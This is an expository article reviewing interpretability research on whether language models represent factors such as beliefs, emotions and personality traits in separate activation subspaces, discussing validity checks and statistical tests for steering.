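A network could track all the parts in two ways. A joint representation holds a probability for every combination of states, and a factored one holds separate beliefs about each part in orthogonal subspaces. If part n has dₙ states, the number of dimensions is

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

A joint representation of three parts with three states each has 26 dimensions, and a factored one has 6. For the five parts in the experiments, the dimensions are 242 and 10, respectively.

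When the parts are independent, the joint and factored representations contain the same information, because each joint probability is a product of the separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities creates interactions in the joint representation that the factored one doesn't have. For example, if the probability of a certain state is 0.2 or 0.8 in each of two parts, the joint probabilities are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64, and the interaction accounts for 15% of their variation.

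Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token and read the activations after the last block. The geometry depends on where the activations are read. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 alone and found the predicted triangle of beliefs at the end of the network but a visibly different pattern after the attention step.

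A linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five parts from the activations. Both hypotheses predict this, because the probability of one part's state is a sum of joint probabilities. They differ in how many components should be needed to explain 95% of the variance. The factored hypothesis predicts 10, and the joint one predicts about 135, since some of its 242 dimensions carry little variance. The network needed about 100 before training and 11 after. This main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint representation, but one with 480 also ended up close to the factored prediction.

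### Finding and comparing subspaces

A low total doesn't show that each part has its own subspace. To find these subspaces, Shai and colleagues used a vary-one procedure:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four parts and let only the fifth vary.
2. Subtract the average activation for that fixed setting, which removes the contribution of the other four.
3. Repeat this for many fixed settings, pool the results and run PCA.

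The leading components span the candidate subspace for the varied part. If the parts influence each other, the researcher can't vary one while holding the rest fixed. For that case, Shai and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts all the beliefs at once from the activations. The weights for each part span its subspace. However, these weights are directions for reading a belief off the activations, and they may differ from the directions in which the activations move when the belief changes.

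One test of the subspaces is whether their dimensions add up. For any two subspaces,

dim(A) + dim(B) − dim(A + B) = dim(A ∩ B)

where A + B is the space they span together and A ∩ B is what they share. Counting dimensions by the 95% rule, the five parts needed 14 in total after training, and the pooled data needed 12, so the subspaces shared little. The total exceeded 10 mainly because the two parts that weren't Mess3 spread over up to four dimensions each.

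Shai and colleagues treat additive dimensions as a sign of orthogonality, but subspaces can pass this test without being orthogonal. Two lines at 45 degrees have one dimension each and two together. Under the 95% rule, any two lines with equal variance pass if they are more than about 26 degrees apart. Their other test is therefore essential. It measures

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_d) / d

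where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θs are the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other, and the two lines at 45 degrees score 0.5. Between random planes in 120 dimensions it averages about 0.02. Untrained networks are a better baseline, because their subspaces overlapped substantially. Training greatly reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of parts, but only between the first two components of each part, which is where the theory places the beliefs.

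The token embeddings were already factored before the first block. They had about 12 important dimensions, the number needed to encode each part separately: two for each of the three parts with three symbols, and three for each of the two parts with four.

### When the parts are not independent

Shai and colleagues also linked the five parts in a chain, so that the symbol from one part affected how the next part behaved. This made the parts' states correlated, but every symbol can be recovered from the tokens, so a network can update a separate probability distribution over each part's states without losing information. The activations again settled at 10 dimensions. Correlated factors can therefore have a factored representation, so a correlation of −0.3 between confidence and politeness would not rule one out.

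Noise is more damaging. In another set of runs, a random token replaced the true one with probability ε. A token that implies an unlikely symbol for one part is more likely to be noise, so the network should also give it less weight when updating its beliefs about the other four parts. Separate beliefs about each part can't represent this dependence. Even so, at every noise level the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to the factored prediction up to ε = 0.05, but gradually added dimensions at ε = 0.1 and above.

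Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers are biased toward factored representations, even when these make predictions worse. A simpler explanation may be that the early stage reflects the order of learning. Networks tend to learn the most useful patterns first, and the links between parts probably improve predictions much less than the parts themselves do.

The result held less clearly for recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time. One with 32 dimensions needed about 10 components, but one with 64 needed about 16. Sixteen is far from the joint prediction but doesn't match the factored one either. A representation between these extremes could track the five parts and the link between each pair, which would take 50 dimensions.

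### Testing a factor in new conditions

Researchers have scored how well networks separate known factors since at least 2017, when Higgins and colleagues proposed a score for image models. It compares inputs that share one factor and differ in the others, and tests whether a classifier can predict the shared factor from the differences between the inputs' codes. Kim and Mnih (2018) showed that a network could get a perfect score while failing to separate one of the factors, and they proposed a corrected version. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three separate scores: whether each coordinate encodes one factor, whether each factor occupies one coordinate, and how well the code predicts the factors. These scores are higher when factors line up with single coordinates, so rotating the activations can lower them. Measures based on directions and subspaces suit language models better, because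 a factor's direction in a language model usually involves many neurons.

Two such measures come from neuroscience. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear classifier on combinations of factors that were absent from its training data. For example, the developer could train a classifier to distinguish confident from hedged replies using only curt replies, then test it on polite replies. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the vectors from one level of a factor to the other, with one vector for each condition.

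Suppose the average activations of two neurons are:

| | Curt | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Confident | (3, 0) | (1, 5) |

A classifier trained on all four points can separate confident from hedged replies perfectly, since the first neuron is zero only for hedged ones. But a classifier trained only on the curt replies puts its boundary at 1.5 on the first neuron and calls both polite replies hedged. One trained only on the polite replies calls both curt replies hedged, so cross-condition accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The vectors from hedged to confident are (3, 0) and (1, 3), so the parallelism score is 0.32.

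The parallelism score ignores the length of each change, so it can miss an interaction. In the earlier example with one coordinate, confidence added 3 to curt replies and 7 to polite ones. Both changes have the same direction, so the score is 1 despite the interaction of 8.9%.

### Hidden context in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used both measures on eleven open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On each trial, a model saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answered "left" or "right". Correct answers earned $25 or $5. A hidden context occasionally switched without warning, which reversed the correct answer for every word. After a switch, a model that has worked out this structure needs only one mistake to change its answers to the other words. Zeng and Wang classed a session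 as showing inference if the model did this significantly more often than chance. About 16% of sessions met this criterion.

They sorted the activations into eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and reward. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four, and one of these splits is by context. For cross-condition generalisation, they trained a classifier on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the results over all 16 choices of training conditions. For the parallelism score, they tried all 24 ways of pairing the conditions in one group with those in the other, and kept the highest score.

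Taking the best of 24 pairings raises the score by chance, so the score should be compared with that of a null model put through the same steps. To build this null model, Zeng and Wang shuffled the order of the dimensions separately within each of the eight conditions. This preserves each condition's values and the relations between its trials, but a direction in one condition no longer corresponds to the same direction in another.

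This null is easy to beat for some splits. Suppose that a network gives each word its own unrelated direction and encodes nothing else. A classifier that separates "baf" and "teq" from the other two words would still generalise well, because the word in each held-out condition also appears in training, under the other context. The score would beat the null even though the network has no general variable for the pair. Word identity makes generalisation harder for the split by context, because the held-out word usually appears in training only in the wrong group, so success on that split is more informative.

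Zeng and Wang also trained classifiers to recognise the context from one pair of words and tested them on a different pair.

| Measure for context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The word's identity, by contrast, was almost perfectly decodable in both kinds of session. The models that solved the task thus had a more general code for context, though ordinary decoding improved nearly as much as generalisation did. The directions were also far from parallel. Their average cosine was 0.495, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees.

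The significance tests treat sessions as independent, but up to 30 sessions came from each model. Larger models showed inference much more often, and context was also easier to decode from their activations. Part of the difference in the table may therefore be due to model size. Shuffling the labels only among sessions of the same model would have avoided this.

Training experiments also give some support. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on text from the task, the share of sessions with inference rose to 76%, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.48 to 0.64, although this training did not target parallelism. They also trained models only to make the directions for context, response and reward more parallel, which raised the share of sessions with inference to 43%. However, this training sorted activations by the correct response, so it may also have taught the models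 something about the task.

### From synthetic data to natural text

Success on synthetic data validates the method, but it doesn't show that a large model trained on natural text has a factored representation. The tests by Houghton and colleagues show that their decomposition recovers an interaction of known size, and the experiments with small transformers show that dimension counts and vary-one subspaces can distinguish a factored representation from a joint one.

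Shai and colleagues call it plausible that large models also factor what they learn, because a joint representation would be far too big. For twenty parts with three states each, a joint representation would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, while a factored one would need 40. This is a good argument against a complete joint representation. But it gives no reason to expect the factors to be ones people have names for, and it doesn't rule out a representation that also tracks the most important links between parts.

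Orthogonality is also easier to achieve in the synthetic setting, where the five parts needed only about 10 of 120 dimensions. Under superposition, a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal.

Natural text also comes without a list of parts to vary. Researchers can control images more closely. Kutluozen and colleagues, for example, set the position of every figure in their drawn scenes. But rewriting a reply to make it more confident usually makes it shorter too, and subtracting the average for each question won't remove that difference, so the vary-one subspace for "confidence" would partly encode length. The developer could cross length with the other two factors, using eight versions of each reply, but this would control only for differences the developer has thought of.

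## Whether a factor means what its name says

A factor named "confidence" could fit the data, beat the null models and recur in every training run, yet actually track reply length. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed to check for it by measuring several traits, each by several methods that have as little in common as possible. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should stay distinct even when they come from the same method (discriminant validity).

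### The multitrait-multimethod table

Suppose the developer measures confidence and politeness in the same 1,000 replies in three ways. The first is a pair of probes trained on labelled text. The second is a pair of prompt contrasts. For each factor, the developer takes the average activation when a prompt tells the model to be confident (or polite), subtracts the average under the default prompt, and scores each reply along the resulting direction. The third is human ratings of the text. The correlations below are invented, and those between two methods measuring the same factor are in bold.

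| | Probe, confidence | Probe, politeness | Contrast, confidence | Contrast, politeness | Ratings, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, politeness | 0.10 | | | | |
| Contrast, confidence | **0.28** | −0.08 | | | |
| Contrast, politeness | −0.08 | **0.28** | 0.59 | | |
| Ratings, confidence | **0.56** | −0.17 | **0.32** | −0.10 | |
| Ratings, politeness | −0.17 | **0.56** | −0.10 | **0.32** | −0.10 |

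The probes and the ratings pass because they correlate with each other at 0.56 on each factor, and neither method gives a correlation above 0.10 between the two factors. The prompt contrasts fail because the confidence contrast correlates at 0.59 with the politeness contrast but at only 0.28 with the confidence probe. Both contrasts probably include whatever changes in the model when it gets any instruction about how to behave.

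These numbers come from a model in which confidence and politeness correlate at −0.3. A developer who used only one method would have estimated that correlation as 0.10, 0.59 or −0.10. Correlations between different methods give a better estimate. The probe for confidence and the ratings of politeness correlate at −0.17, and dividing by 0.56, the correlation between the two methods when they measure the same factor, gives −0.3. Confirmatory factor analysis makes this correction for the whole table at once if the researcher lets the unique parts of the two measures from each method correlate. The table has fifteen correlations and the factor model has ten parameters (six loadings, one factor correlation and three correlations between unique parts), which leaves five degrees of freedom to test the model.

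The check is less informative the more similar the methods are. If human raters mistake long replies for polite ones, and the probes were trained on labels from similar raters, the two methods will agree because both measure length.

### Occupational roles

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites Campbell and Fiske and applies their reasoning to directions in activation space. The study covers six occupational roles, among them a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporations law and a cashier, in two small chat models. A role's vector is the model's activation on a question when the prompt assigns the role, minus its activation on the same question under the default prompt. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from other fields. If the lawyer role had been tested only on legal questions, its vector might have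 represented law as a subject rather than the role.

The two sets of questions serve as two methods. The table gives cosines between vectors. The last row follows from the angles the study reports between two deliberately similar roles.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same role, own field against other fields | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Different roles, own field against other fields | 0.37 | 0.55 |
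| Mergers lawyer against law professor, all questions | 0.60–0.66 | 0.80 |

On both models, a role's two vectors resemble each other more than they resemble the vectors of other roles. But Campbell and Fiske also wanted measurements of one trait by different methods to agree more than measurements of different traits by one method. Llama's vectors for the lawyer and the professor come close to failing this test, because they are about as similar to each other as two vectors for a single role. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the last row averages over 30 runs and both sets of questions, which removes noise and raises the cosine.

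Repeated runs gave nearly the same vector each time, and every run's vector was closest to its own role's average. This is evidence that the vectors are reliable, but a vector for the wrong thing could be reliable too. The vectors also share a weakness with the invented prompt contrasts, because between 36% and 84% of each one's squared length lies along a direction common to all six roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ruled out answer length and an instruction about format as causes of this common direction. They suggest comparing it with the axis that Lu and colleagues found between the default assistant and other characters.

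### Valence and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared two methods, activations and human ratings, in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the 45 emotions with ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, which is evidence of convergent validity. Testing discriminant validity also requires the correlations of the first component with arousal and of the second with valence.

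Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, reports all four for the open model Gemma 2 27B, in the version without assistant training. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication, following the original design, and Hollowell read the activations at layer 31 of 46.

| | Rated pleasure | Rated arousal |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.72 | −0.13 |
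| Second component | −0.02 | 0.67 |

This is the pattern we would expect if the names are accurate. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the emotion labels matched either of the two high correlations. The result also shows that a model can have such axes without being trained as an assistant, although Claude's stories may account for some of the similarity to Claude.

Even so, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. When the analysis includes only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer falls on the second component. Its correlation with that component also changes sign several times before layer 27. This may be because the second and third components explain similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%), so small changes in the data can rotate them. Together they predict arousal better than the second does alone, with a multiple correlation of 0.75 at layer 31. Gemma may therefore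 encode arousal quite consistently in the plane of these two components, while PCA places the axes differently each time. That would support the claim that the activations contain arousal, but not that arousal is the second factor.

Another of Hollowell's checks needs a null model, such as random rotation. On human-written text, the correlations between the readings of the 171 emotion vectors closely matched the cosines between the vectors (0.907). But vectors that point in similar directions give correlated readings even on activations with no structure.

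Hollowell also looked at the tokens on which each vector was most active, which researchers often use to choose names. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. When a document contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A researcher who named the vectors after their strongest tokens would have misnamed many of them.

### Other models and other stories

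van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, varied the source of the stories as well as the model. They used two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each write nine stories per emotion. Both models then read both sets. For these two models, the table gives the highest correlation at any layer, whereas the larger studies used one layer chosen beforehand.

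| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appears in every row. Arousal depends more on the source of the stories than on the model processing them. On the Apertus stories, its correlation is barely above chance. With about 160 rated words, unrelated ratings produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the highest correlation across 30 or 40 layers could plausibly reach 0.17 by chance. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the Gemma stories vary more in intensity, but they didn't test this.

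The valence result depends on the layer. In Apertus, the first component was unrelated to valence until about halfway through the network, but its correlation with valence was above 0.60 from layer 21 of 32 onward. When Gemma-4-E4B was run on the Apertus stories, the correlation peaked early, fell to nearly zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2. A researcher who followed the original study and looked only at a layer two thirds of the way through would probably have reported that Gemma-4-E4B has no valence axis. The overall arrangement of emotions changed little between those layers, so valence had probably moved to another component rather than disappeared.

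Language models wrote all these stories. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for the correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. At every layer, they made a two-dimensional map from these distances and rotated and rescaled it to match human ratings of valence and arousal as closely as possible. They compared this match with the matches from 2,000 shuffles of the labels.

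The match was significant at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma and 17 of 32 in Mistral, including the last 14. At the 5% level, about two layers in each model would be significant by chance. This is good evidence, independent of stories from a model, that the map is related to the ratings. But one score covers both dimensions, so a map that captured only valence could still match significantly. Because of the rotation, the test also applies only to the plane, not to its individual axes.

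The map leaves out most of the variation. Choi and Weber used the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues, to measure how evenly the variance is spread over dimensions. The ratio was about 17 for Gemma, whereas a two-factor structure would give at most 2. With 20 emotions, the maximum is 19, reached when all emotions are equally far apart. However, the classifiers averaged above 90% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, so most distances were close to 1 and a nearly even spread was almost unavoidable. The high ratio is therefore weak evidence against two factors, but the study gives no evidence for exactly two either.

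### Axes fitted to the ratings

Researchers can also use the ratings to find the axes. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B rated the valence and arousal of 27 emotion words. The researchers computed a vector for each emotion from labelled texts, took the principal components of these vectors, and used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to find the combination of components that best predicted each rating.

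| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Best single component, 27 emotions | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Fitted axis, same 27 emotions | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Fitted axis, 44,728 other words with human ratings | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The second row is the weakest evidence of the three, because a regression with enough components can match almost any ratings. Without the penalty, a fit using ten components would correlate at about 0.62 with random ratings of 27 emotions, and a fit using twenty at about 0.88. The penalty lowers these figures, but measuring by how much would require rerunning the fit on shuffled ratings.

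An unsupervised component is stronger evidence than a fitted axis because PCA has no access to the ratings. When the first component correlates with valence at 0.89, valence accounts for much of the main variation among the emotions. A fitted axis shows only that valence can be predicted, and a researcher might be able to fit one for word length too. But searching unsupervised components for the best match requires a correction. The best of 26 components would typically correlate at about 0.44 with unrelated ratings, so the 0.54 for arousal is unimpressive.

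The third row is a fairer test of the fitted axes, because the regression never used those ratings. The valence axis passes, but the arousal axis explains about 5% of the variance in human ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. Their use of the model's own ratings might also have inflated the fit, because the same model supplied both the ratings and the representations. But replacing the model's ratings with human ones did not weaken the fit, and raised it to 0.95 for arousal.

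### Structure that is already in the words

Sad stories contain sad words, so valence might appear in the activations without any computation by the network. Researchers had already found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of simple word embeddings. Hollowell tested whether the words alone could explain valence by averaging Gemma's token embeddings, which no layer had yet processed, over the same stories.

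| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and rated pleasure | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and rated arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance of first two components | 23%, 15% | 27%, 13% |
| Similarity of the arrangement to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

The embeddings already have much of the structure, including variance shares almost identical to those that seemed to link Gemma with Claude. Agreement in variance shares is therefore weak evidence of what either network computes. Valence becomes clearer with depth, but Hollowell doesn't report a test of the increase from 0.48 to 0.72, and with 45 emotions both figures are imprecise.

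Hollowell concludes that the network computes arousal rather than getting it from the embeddings. That is plausible, but the table covers only the second component of the embeddings. Arousal could be in the third or fourth, as it was in some of the network's layers. One could settle this by testing whether several components of the embeddings together predict arousal ratings better than they predict shuffled ratings.

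Gemma learned its embeddings from text, so valence in the embeddings is still something the model represents. But testing whether the model works out how a character feels from the situation would require stories that separate feelings from vocabulary, such as one in which a cheerful narrator describes a disaster. None of these studies used such stories.

### Are trait directions orthogonal?

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five traits, while *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) found cosines from −0.55 to 0.68 between the trait directions. These results may not conflict, because angles are ambiguous in general and the two studies used different estimators, which can give different angles even on the same activations.

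Suppose that extraversion moves activations along one neuron and openness along another, and that the two traits correlate at 0.5 across the texts. Regressions that predict each trait from the activations use only that trait's neuron, so their directions are orthogonal. Subtracting the average activation of introverted texts from that of extraverted texts instead gives a direction along (1, 0.5), because extraverted texts are also more open on average. The same method gives (0.5, 1) for openness, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.8. In general, if the traits correlate at r, the cosine is 2r/(1 + r²) for differences of averages and zero for regression.

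| | *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* | *Activation-Space Personality Steering* |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Regression of trait scores on activations | Average of high texts minus average of low texts |
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Mainly Llama 3 8B |
| Data | Replies in the voice of 406 fictional characters | Dialogues labelled high or low on one trait |
| Source of trait scores | The same model's questionnaire answers | The dataset's labels |
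| Cosines between traits | Close to zero | −0.55 to 0.68 |

The difference in estimators could explain the disagreement by itself, but the models and data also differ. Deciding between these explanations would require running both estimators on the same set of activations.

Near-orthogonal weights would not be strong evidence that two traits are separate. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait before fitting that trait's weights. Each trait has ten questions on a five-point scale, so the fit has at most 41 data points, one per possible score. Each activation has thousands of entries, so many sets of weights fit perfectly, and noise pushes the cosine between any two traits' weights towards zero.

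That paper provides better evidence in a comparison that resembles a multitrait-multimethod table. It computed each direction from the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the reply. Regression directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well across these positions, and those for different traits did not. The directions of greatest variance for the same trait were nearly orthogonal across positions, and those for different traits tended to align, so they failed both parts of the check. The regression directions also separated adjectives that describe the high and low ends of each trait, which supports their names.

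Bhandari and colleagues report negative cosines between neuroticism and the other four traits, and positive cosines among those four. Reversing neuroticism to give emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of 0.39. The trait directions may therefore share a component that reflects how likeable or well-adjusted a text sounds. This could be a real feature of the traits, which also correlate in people, or a result of how the dataset's writers portrayed "high" and "low", and only a second method could distinguish the two explanations.

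Bhandari and colleagues also found that three components accounted for over 90% of the variance among the five directions in each of four models. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because five directions span at most four dimensions around their mean, so three components would account for 75% of the variance even if all five were orthogonal.

When they forced the directions to be orthogonal, steering became much less effective, so they separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5. They suggest that full separation moves the directions away from the activations the model normally produces. In the two-neuron example, for instance, removing the openness direction (0.5, 1) from the extraversion direction (1, 0.5) leaves (0.6, −0.3), which raises extraversion and lowers openness, a combination found in few texts. But the regression direction in the same example changes extraversion alone,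 so the weaker steering doesn't show that the traits are inseparable.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trained its probes one after another, each on activations already steered along the earlier probes' directions, and obtained nearly orthogonal directions. The training procedure produced this orthogonality, so it is little evidence about the original activations. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", but steering with the "nervous" vector changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a later finding by Bhandari and colleagues that Big Five directions are dependent, and derives directions for combinations of traits directly instead of assuming that single-trait directions add up.

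### A whole pattern of correlations

Human traits correlate, so a model that represents them as people do should have correlated directions for them. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested this in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, using seven questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had completed. The questionnaires have 16 subscales, including empathic concern, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five, so the human data give 120 correlations between pairs of subscales to compare with the models'. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, seven base models and seven trained to follow instructions.

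For the behavioural part, a model received one student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the student's answers to the others. Larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations but exaggerated it. Among the instruction-trained models, the slope relating model correlations to human ones rose from about 0.5 in the smallest to 1.53 in the largest.

To collect activations, Hsu and colleagues gave a model full sets of invented questionnaire answers, with the items of one subscale at their maximum or minimum and the others random. The difference between the average activations for the maximum and minimum answers gave a direction for that subscale. Randomising the other items removes the problem in the two-neuron example, because the answers in the high-extraversion prompts indicate no more openness, on average, than those in the low-extraversion prompts. If two directions are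 still similar, the similarity must come from the model or from the wording of the items.

The researchers then correlated the cosines between the 16 directions with the human correlations.

| Model | Instruction-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Qwen 7B reached 0.42 after instruction training, and no base model exceeded 0.14. Controlling for similarity in the items' wording changed the result by less than 0.03 in every model, so similar wording did not explain the match. Qwen 14B still showed a clear match when the questionnaires' names were removed from the prompts.

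A broad distinction between good and bad might still explain much of the match with the human table. Life satisfaction, positive affect and peace of mind are pleasant, while loneliness, negative affect and neuroticism are not, so directions that reflected only valence would reproduce many of the table's signs. The researchers could control for the valence of each subscale as they did for wording.

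The results for base models seem to conflict with Hollowell's, perhaps because the tasks differ. To represent the emotion in a story, a model only has to read the story. In the questionnaire task, it has to play the part of a person described by 114 answers, and instruction training probably makes that easier. The low scores may therefore be due to the method rather than a lack of structure in base models.

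A second analysis, by Hsu and colleagues, supports this. They trained probes to predict students' answers from the activations just before the model responded, then correlated the predicted subscale scores. These correlations matched the human pattern at about 0.8, even in the two base models tested. The probes also exaggerated the correlations, with slopes of 1.38 to 1.77. However, when the researchers ran the same procedure on random data with known correlations, noise alone raised the slope to about 1.5, so most of the apparent exaggeration inside the models could come from the probes.

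The probes were also trained on real students' answers, whereas the directions used no human data, so the probes are weaker evidence of how the model organises traits. Across the 14 models, those with more human-like directions also exaggerated human correlations more in their answers (r = 0.68). This suggests a link, but the models come from only two families, so they aren't independent.

### Which parts of the claim the studies tested

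The columns in the table below match the five parts of the claim about confidence and politeness. The fifth part is that the network uses the factors, but the table records only whether a study steered the model. Steering provides some evidence about use, but it isn't conclusive.

| Study | Number | Indicators | Separate | Names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
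| Hollowell | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| van der Ben and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Choi and Weber | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bhandari and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
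| Hsu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The emotion studies that use PCA get a "No" for separateness because PCA produces uncorrelated components from any data. Choi and Weber get "Partly" for names because their test can't distinguish valence from arousal.

No study tested which indicators belong to which factor. Hsu and colleagues could test this with their existing method by computing a direction for each of the 114 questionnaire items instead of one for each subscale. If the model has a factor for loneliness, the directions for the twenty loneliness items should resemble each other more than they resemble the directions for negative affect or life satisfaction items.

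## Whether the network uses the factor

The last part of the developer's claim is that the network uses confidence and politeness when it produces replies. A factor model can fit perfectly even if this is false, because it only describes how the probe readings vary together. A single internal variable might drive C1, C2 and C3 and also shape the reply, or later layers might respond to the three quantities separately or ignore all of them. The correlations among the probe readings could be the same in all three cases, but in the last two the factor would be only a convenient summary. The steering results from the emotion and personality studies don't settle this, because a vector can change a model's output without acting through a single factor.

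### Effects in proportion to loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, distinguish the basic one-factor model, Xᵢ = λᵢξ + εᵢ, from the structural model, which researchers often confuse with it. The structural model adds that the indicators have no effects of their own and that outside variables affect them only through the factor.

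Researchers can test the structural model without observing the factor. Let Z be an outside variable, such as a treatment that an experimenter assigns at random. If Z is related to the indicators only through the factor, the average of Xᵢ at Z = z is λᵢ times the average of the factor at Z = z. Moving Z from z* to z must then change the indicators in proportion to their loadings, so that

[E(Xᵢ | Z = z) − E(Xᵢ | Z = z*)] / λᵢ

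is the same for every indicator.

Suppose three indicators have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Effects of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 fit the structural model, because dividing each effect by its loading gives 0.5. The treatment has raised the factor by half a standard deviation. Effects of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.20 give 0.5, 0.08 and 0.5, but this mismatch counts against the model only if it is too large to be explained by error in the estimates. If the loadings are known and each group has 100 replies, χ² is about 3.8 with two degrees of freedom, below the 5% limit of 6.0. With 500 replies in each group, χ² is about 19, which is enough to reject the model.

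In practice the researcher has to estimate the loadings, which takes at least three indicators and the assumption that their unique parts are unrelated. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore offer a second test that doesn't use the loadings. It needs at least three values of Z and checks whether every change in Z produces effects in the same proportions. This test can miss failures. For example, two treatments would pass if one had effects of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.20 and the other had exactly twice those effects.

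Z can be a treatment or a later outcome, even an outcome that is related to the factor only through a common cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used deaths to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that a single factor seems to explain well. In a study of about 13,000 people, those in the top third of the scale were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third. For four of the items taken separately, the ratio was between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", it was 0.98.

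The first test gave a χ² of 57 with four degrees of freedom, and the second, which combined deaths with earlier exercise habits, gave 142 with eight. Both decisively reject the structural model. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still think the scale is useful, but they don't think it measures one factor with uniform effects. The tests don't show which model is right. It might have several factors, or items with their own effects. Passing these tests wouldn't have proved the structural model either, though it would become more credible if it passed tests with many treatments and outcomes.

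### Steering as the treatment

The same reasoning suggests a test for steering. The version below is a proposal derived from VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, not a method that they put forward:

1. Measure the indicators on unsteered replies and estimate their loadings.
2. Assign prompts at random to steering with a confidence vector or to no steering.
3. Measure the same indicators on the new replies, and divide each change by its loading.

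If the vector acts only on the factor and the indicators respond only to the factor, dividing each indicator's change by its loading should give the same result within error. The test also extends to two factors. With the loadings from the developer's original table, steering that raises confidence by a and politeness by b should change the six indicators by 0.8a, 0.7a, 0.6a, 0.8b, 0.7b and 0.6b. Because the six effects depend on only two unknowns, a and b, there are four constraints to test.

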